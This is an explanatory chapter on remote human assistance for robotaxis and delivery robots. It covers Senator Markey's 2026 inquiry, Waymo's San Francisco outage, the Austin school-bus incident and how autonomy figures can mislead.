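Much of the public information about robotaxi helpers comes from a US Senate inquiry. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and to six companies working on driverless cars. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) compares their answers.

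### Who decides and who drives

Remote assistance means advising a vehicle that still drives itself, while remote driving means steering it from a distance. Six of the seven companies told Markey that their staff only assist. Tesla's staff mostly do the same, but as a last resort they may take over a car moving at 2 miles an hour or less and drive it at up to 10. The table combines the companies' letters with the signal delays that Markey's office collected.

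| Company | What the remote person can do | Average one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not given |
| May Mobility | Approve a choice the vehicle proposes, or suggest one | 100–140 ms |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan, or suggest another path | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, order short moves, drive at up to 10 mph | Not given |
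| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | Only a worst case: 333 ms |

Remote assistance can come close to driving. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at a fixed angle, to get it off a fast road. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

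All the companies say their software keeps authority over the driving because it can reject unsafe advice. In its letter, Waymo describes a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The vehicles should also be able to cope if no advice comes. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explained that a truck whose request goes unanswered should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This is close to what Zilberstein called a strong system, since a late reply delays the vehicle but should not cause a crash.

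Waymo and Tesla use robot-gated systems, in which the car decides when to ask for help. Waymo's agents don't watch any particular car, and Tesla's agents can connect to a car only when software assigns them a request. One person can therefore help many cars, but a car that doesn't detect its own mistake gets no help.

Markey's office treats long signal delays as a serious risk, which is reasonable for remote driving. At 10 miles an hour, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, so a remote driver whose video is delayed by that much sees the car more than a metre behind its real position. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of this length can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla, whose staff may drive cars remotely, gave no figure for its delay. The concern is weaker when staff only advise a stationary car. Waymo puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter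 of seconds", most of which must be spent looking at the scene and responding. The extra tenth of a second the signal takes to reach the Philippines, where about half of Waymo's agents work, therefore matters very little.

### What 70 agents can do

Waymo told Markey that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, close to the 40 in the earlier queueing example. The number on the road per agent is probably lower, since some vehicles will be charging or parked.

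The company also reported more than 400,000 paid trips a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 106 seconds per trip. If each request takes 10 seconds, agents working without a pause could handle about ten per trip. Agents busy a third of the time would handle three or four per trip, and agents busy 3 percent of the time would handle about one for every three trips. The published figures are consistent with all of these cases, so they set an upper limit on how much help the cars receive but don't show how much they need.

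Waymo's cars contact an agent in ambiguous situations "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed." Waymo says a car usually resolves the question itself before anyone replies.

Under the expected-cost rule, a confident car should ask for help only if asking has almost no downside. This holds if the car keeps driving and an agent is idle, but not if the car waits for the answer or other cars need the agent.

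### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published after the power came back, gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request a remote agent's confirmation that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

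This time the requests spiked and formed a backlog. In some cases the delayed answers added to congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But Waymo didn't publish how many crossings involved a request, how many cars stood waiting or for how long, so we can't calculate a success rate.

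A rough calculation suggests that the total amount of work was not the problem. Suppose every one of the 7,000 crossings had produced a 30-second check. That would have taken 58 hours of agents' time, which 70 agents could supply in 50 minutes. (Waymo gave the figure of 70 two months later, and it may have had a different number on duty that day.)

A spike in requests was harder to handle than this total suggests. Waymo matches each request with an agent certified for that type, so some of the 70 agents may not have been able to help. A car waiting at a junction also blocks the traffic behind it, which may include other Waymo cars. The resulting jam probably produced more confusing situations and so more requests, although Waymo's account doesn't establish this.

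The design fault was that the threshold for requesting a check stayed the same as the fleet grew, even though each check could now delay requests from many other cars.

Raising the threshold for asking for help is one remedy, but it leads to more mistakes. Waymo's main remedy is to send its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark signals "more decisively". Knowing that the whole district has lost power gives a car an explanation for a dark signal. If that reduces the car's uncertainty, it can ask for help less often without taking more risk.

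This also changes how much each human decision covers. The agents had been answering nearly the same question at one junction after another, but a person who confirms an outage once can settle part of that question for every car in the area. Cars must still handle local conditions, such as the hand signals of police officers who were directing traffic at some junctions during the outage. Waymo has not published request rates or errors from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it improved the cars' information and how much it only made them drive less cautiously.

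The remedy is also specific to power cuts. An earthquake or a flood could cause hundreds of cars to send a different request at once. Zoox has a more general safeguard. It monitors how busy its helpers are and, if they are overstretched, reduces the number of available robotaxis, calls in more staff or moves requests to another centre. This should work well when demand builds over an hour, but it is less useful against a sudden spike because the cars are already on the road and have to go somewhere.

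### A wrong answer in Austin

Three weeks after remote help came too late in San Francisco, a remote helper in Austin, Texas, responded in time but gave the wrong answer. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), released on 3 March, gives a preliminary account of the Austin incident.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on a street with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, and Texas law required traffic to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

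The Waymo car sent an agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went by. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Another vehicle followed the car, and nobody was hit.

The trigger worked in this case, since the car stopped and requested help when it was uncertain about something that mattered. A lower threshold for requesting help or a faster reply would have made no difference. If the car had stayed where it was until the bus moved off, it would have obeyed the law with only a short delay, but the person's reply led it to stop waiting.

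The wording of the question may have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so "No" could mean that the agent saw some other vehicle, saw a bus with its lights off, or couldn't make out any signals. The car treated the answer as permission to go, and nobody can tell from a log that records only "No" which of these the agent meant. Separate questions about the type of vehicle, the lights and the stop arms would be clearer, especially if the agent could answer "can't tell" and the car would then stay stopped. But an agent who wasn't looking properly could have got those questions wrong too.

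The preliminary account doesn't explain why the agent said "No". Markey's office asks whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether the picture was out of date. The lack of a licence seems an unlikely explanation, because the staff without US licences are those Waymo employs abroad, and this agent was in Michigan. An ordinary signal delay is also unlikely, since the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. A frozen picture or a poor view of the bus seems more plausible.

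Work pressure is another possibility that the published facts can't confirm or rule out. Waymo measures how quickly its agents handle requests and how often they are correct, and it withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake. May Mobility's helpers take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. None of the seven companies published how often its helpers give wrong answers, so outsiders can't compare how these arrangements affect accuracy.

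Austin's school district had reported several Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year. The federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry in October 2025, and in December Waymo notified it of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The agent's mistake came a month later. When the NTSB released its account, it had not determined a probable cause and intended to issue safety recommendations.

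### When a robot should overrule its helper

Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles will ignore dangerous advice. It does, but the assurance is more believable for some kinds of advice than for others. If a helper suggests a path that a cyclist is blocking, the car's own sensors can detect the conflict. But if the car requests help because its software can't identify what is in front of it, it has little basis for rejecting the helper's answer.

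It may still have some basis, because being unsure is different from having no idea. Suppose the car puts the chance that the bus's signals are active at 90 percent. Suppose also that helpers answer this kind of question correctly 95 percent of the time, whether the signals are on or off. The chance that the signals are active after a "No" is then

0.90 × 0.05 / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.32

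The helper's "No" has cut the probability that the signals are active from 90 percent to 32 percent, which is still far too high to drive past children. If passing an active bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when that probability is below about 0.1 percent. A single "No" from such a helper is enough only if the car's estimate was already below about 2 percent.

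These numbers are invented, and the NTSB's account doesn't give the car's own estimate. But the calculation shows that a robot can give weight to an answer without treating it as final. In this example, a second "No" from another helper would be enough to release a car that started with a probability of up to about 26 percent. That assumes the two helpers make mistakes independently, which they won't if both are looking at the same blurred picture.

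A car that overrules people too readily may sit in front of a fire station because its software has mistaken a banner for a barrier, and a helper who has spoken to the fire crew can't move it. Requesting help is also pointless if the car will stay put whatever the helper answers.

A sensible compromise would let one remote helper make a car more cautious immediately, but require more than that helper's word before the car leaves a stop that protects somebody. For a school bus, the extra evidence could be a second helper's opinion or the car's own observation that the bus's stop arms have folded in. Most questions don't need this safeguard. For example, a helper who tells a car it may drive round a parked van can do little damage, as long as the car keeps checking for obstacles.

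### Delivery robots in Seoul and the United States

Delivery robots are slower and lighter than cars, so a wrong answer usually does less harm, and their operators have been somewhat more willing to publish figures about human help. Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food delivery platform Baemin, began robot deliveries from a shop in Seoul's Gangnam district in February 2025. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports how the service had changed by December 2026:

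| | At launch | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 4 | More than 20 |
| Distance driven autonomously per month | 56 km | More than 7,000 km |
| Robots per remote operator | 2 or 3 | More than 20 |
| Remote interventions per delivery | Not given | One-eighth of the launch rate |

Lim (2026), in *Baemin’s delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own*, reports Woowa Brothers’ own figure that the robots covered 99.2 percent of their distance without human intervention.

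The headline that 99.2 percent of *journeys* needed no help is a mistake. It implies that a person was involved in only 8 deliveries out of 1,000, but if the figure refers to distance, a person could be involved in every delivery, taking over for 8 metres of each kilometre. The number of interventions per delivery would show which is closer to the truth, but Woowa Brothers published only how far that number had fallen.

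The rise in robots per operator fits the fall in interventions quite well. If each intervention takes as long as before and each robot makes as many deliveries per hour, an eightfold fall lets one person cover eight times as many robots, or 16 to 24. But the operator's job also changed, and the company credits this change for the improvement. Operators at first had to watch every robot continuously, whereas now the software gives them a task only when a robot needs something.

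This makes the fall in interventions harder to interpret. People who watch a robot often step in before it gets stuck, as Olsen and Wood found in their maze, so some interventions may have disappeared because nobody was watching. Those interventions were unnecessary if the robots coped without them, but the lower number partly reflects neglect if the robots got stuck or annoyed pedestrians without asking for help. Reassuringly, deliveries did not get slower. Between March 2025 and October 2026, the average distance per order rose by 17 percent while the time from dispatch to pickup fell by 17 percent.

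Overseeing more than 20 robots is also probably less demanding for one operator than it sounds. Twenty robots working 14 hours a day are on duty for 8,400 hours in a 30-day month. At a walking pace of 5 kilometres an hour, they would need only 1,400 hours to cover 7,000 kilometres, so on average three or four would be moving at any moment. The ratio can't go much higher at present, because it already covers roughly the whole fleet. Lee writes that one operator "can" oversee that many robots, while Edaily's *배민 로봇 딜리 상용화 2년, 배달 거리 늘고 시간 줄었다* (2026) describes it as the number each operator is responsible for. With a fleet this small, the service could be relying on one attentive person, who might not be enough in a sudden cloudburst.

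*2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다* (전, 2026) reports that Kim Byung-oh, head of the company's robotics laboratory, expects robot delivery to become profitable with 2,000 to 3,000 robots nationwide. At 20 robots per operator, that fleet would need 100 to 150 operators at a time. They could share one queue, which should let each cover more robots than a lone operator can.

Serve Robotics, an American company, has published less about how often people help its robots. *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (Streeter, 2026) describes how the company divides authority. A robot that detects that it can't get through, or can't continue within its safety limits, flags the problem, and a remote supervisor gives it corrective guidance. If a robot detects an impact, the case goes immediately to a supervisor and, if necessary, to an incident team that decides whether to fetch the robot.

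BTW Media's *serve robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* notes that there is no public figure for how often Serve's deliveries need remote assistance, even though the business depends on that rate because every request uses paid time. According to *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026), Serve announced in December 2026 that new navigation software had cut supervisors' interventions by a third in its early rollout and raised speeds by more than 50 percent in difficult, crowded places.

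Because the original number of interventions is unknown, we can't tell how many remain after a drop of a third. It also matters whether interventions are counted per kilometre or per hour. If they fell by a third per kilometre but the robots went one and a half times as fast, each robot would need help just as often per hour as before, because two-thirds times one and a half is one. Customers would get their food sooner and each delivery would use less human time, but a supervisor could not look after any more robots.

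### Three measures of autonomy

Share of distance, requests per trip and robots per operator are different measures, though people often treat them as interchangeable. The table uses three invented robots to show how much they can differ. Each robot makes one-kilometre trips that take 20 minutes, and the last column assumes that the operator is always busy.

| Robot | Requests | What the person does | Distance without a person driving | Person's time per trip | Most robots per operator |
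|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One every ten trips | Drives it 80 m in 4 minutes | 99.2% | 24 s | 50 |
| B | Two per trip | Drives it 4 m in 30 seconds | 99.2% | 60 s | 20 |
| C | Two per trip | Answers a question in 10 seconds | 100% | 20 s | 60 |

Robots A and B cover the same share of their distance on their own, but B asks for help 20 times as often. Robot C asks as often as B, but one person can look after three times as many C robots as B robots. Measured by distance, C is also 100 percent autonomous, because answering a question doesn't move a robot. The same measure gives 100 percent for every robotaxi whose helpers only give advice, however often it asks.

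The share of distance that robots drive themselves is most useful for showing how much driving people still do, but it changes very little once it is high. In August 2026, Kim put the robots' share at about 99 percent and described the remaining work as a fight over the last 1 percent. A rise from exactly 99 to 99.2 percent would cut people's share by a fifth, though it could be mistaken for a rounding difference.

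Requests per trip comes closer to showing how often a robot meets something it can't handle, but it also depends on the designers' threshold for requesting help. Waymo could halve its requests overnight by no longer sending them when its cars are confident, and the lower number wouldn't show whether the cars drove any worse.

The number of robots per operator determines much of the cost of human help. Like fan-out, it can rise because the robots have improved or because the company lets robots and customers wait longer.

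None of the three measures includes wrong answers, or mistakes that a robot makes without asking. The Austin car drove its whole route past the bus, sent one question and got an answer, so the episode would count as a success on all three.

### What the companies leave out

Markey asked each company how often its vehicles call for help and what proportion of those calls change the vehicle's plan. None gave a figure. May Mobility replied that such numbers aren't standardised and could mislead. Waymo said the raw number of requests was "not material" to judging its cars, partly because the cars resolve most requests themselves.

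Both have a point about the raw number, because a cautious company that asks whenever it might help would look worse than a reckless one that never asks. But Markey also asked what proportion of requests alter the vehicle's plan, which would do much to separate unnecessary confirmations from real help. Waymo withheld that too, as a trade secret. May Mobility's objection is a good reason for regulators to define the terms, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing.

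Percentages can be misleading without totals. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by 2026. Suppose there were 100 interactions in some period in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other 10 stayed the same, the total has dropped to about 11, a large improvement. If the total is still 100, interactions about obstacles have fallen from 90 to 6, but all others have risen from 10 to 94. Motional presents the change as a sign of better performance, and it probably is one, but the percentages are consistent with both cases.

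Outside audits provide some of the missing information. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD visited one of Waymo's assistance centres, examined its training and daily work, and confirmed that the agents assist the cars but don't drive them. Such an audit can check that procedures exist and people follow them, but the findings Waymo described to Markey include no rate of requests or errors.

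Failures are the hardest thing to learn about from the companies. Markey also asked for every crash or near miss in which remote help played a part. Motional said it had none. Waymo cited confidentiality and declined to answer on 17 February 2026, five weeks after its agent had answered "No" in Austin. It pointed out that it publishes its collision reports with unredacted descriptions, but those would not cover the Austin incident, which involved no collision. The NTSB released the agent's answer two weeks later. Its investigators could reconstruct what the traffic did because the school bus carried cameras to catch drivers who ignore its stop arms.
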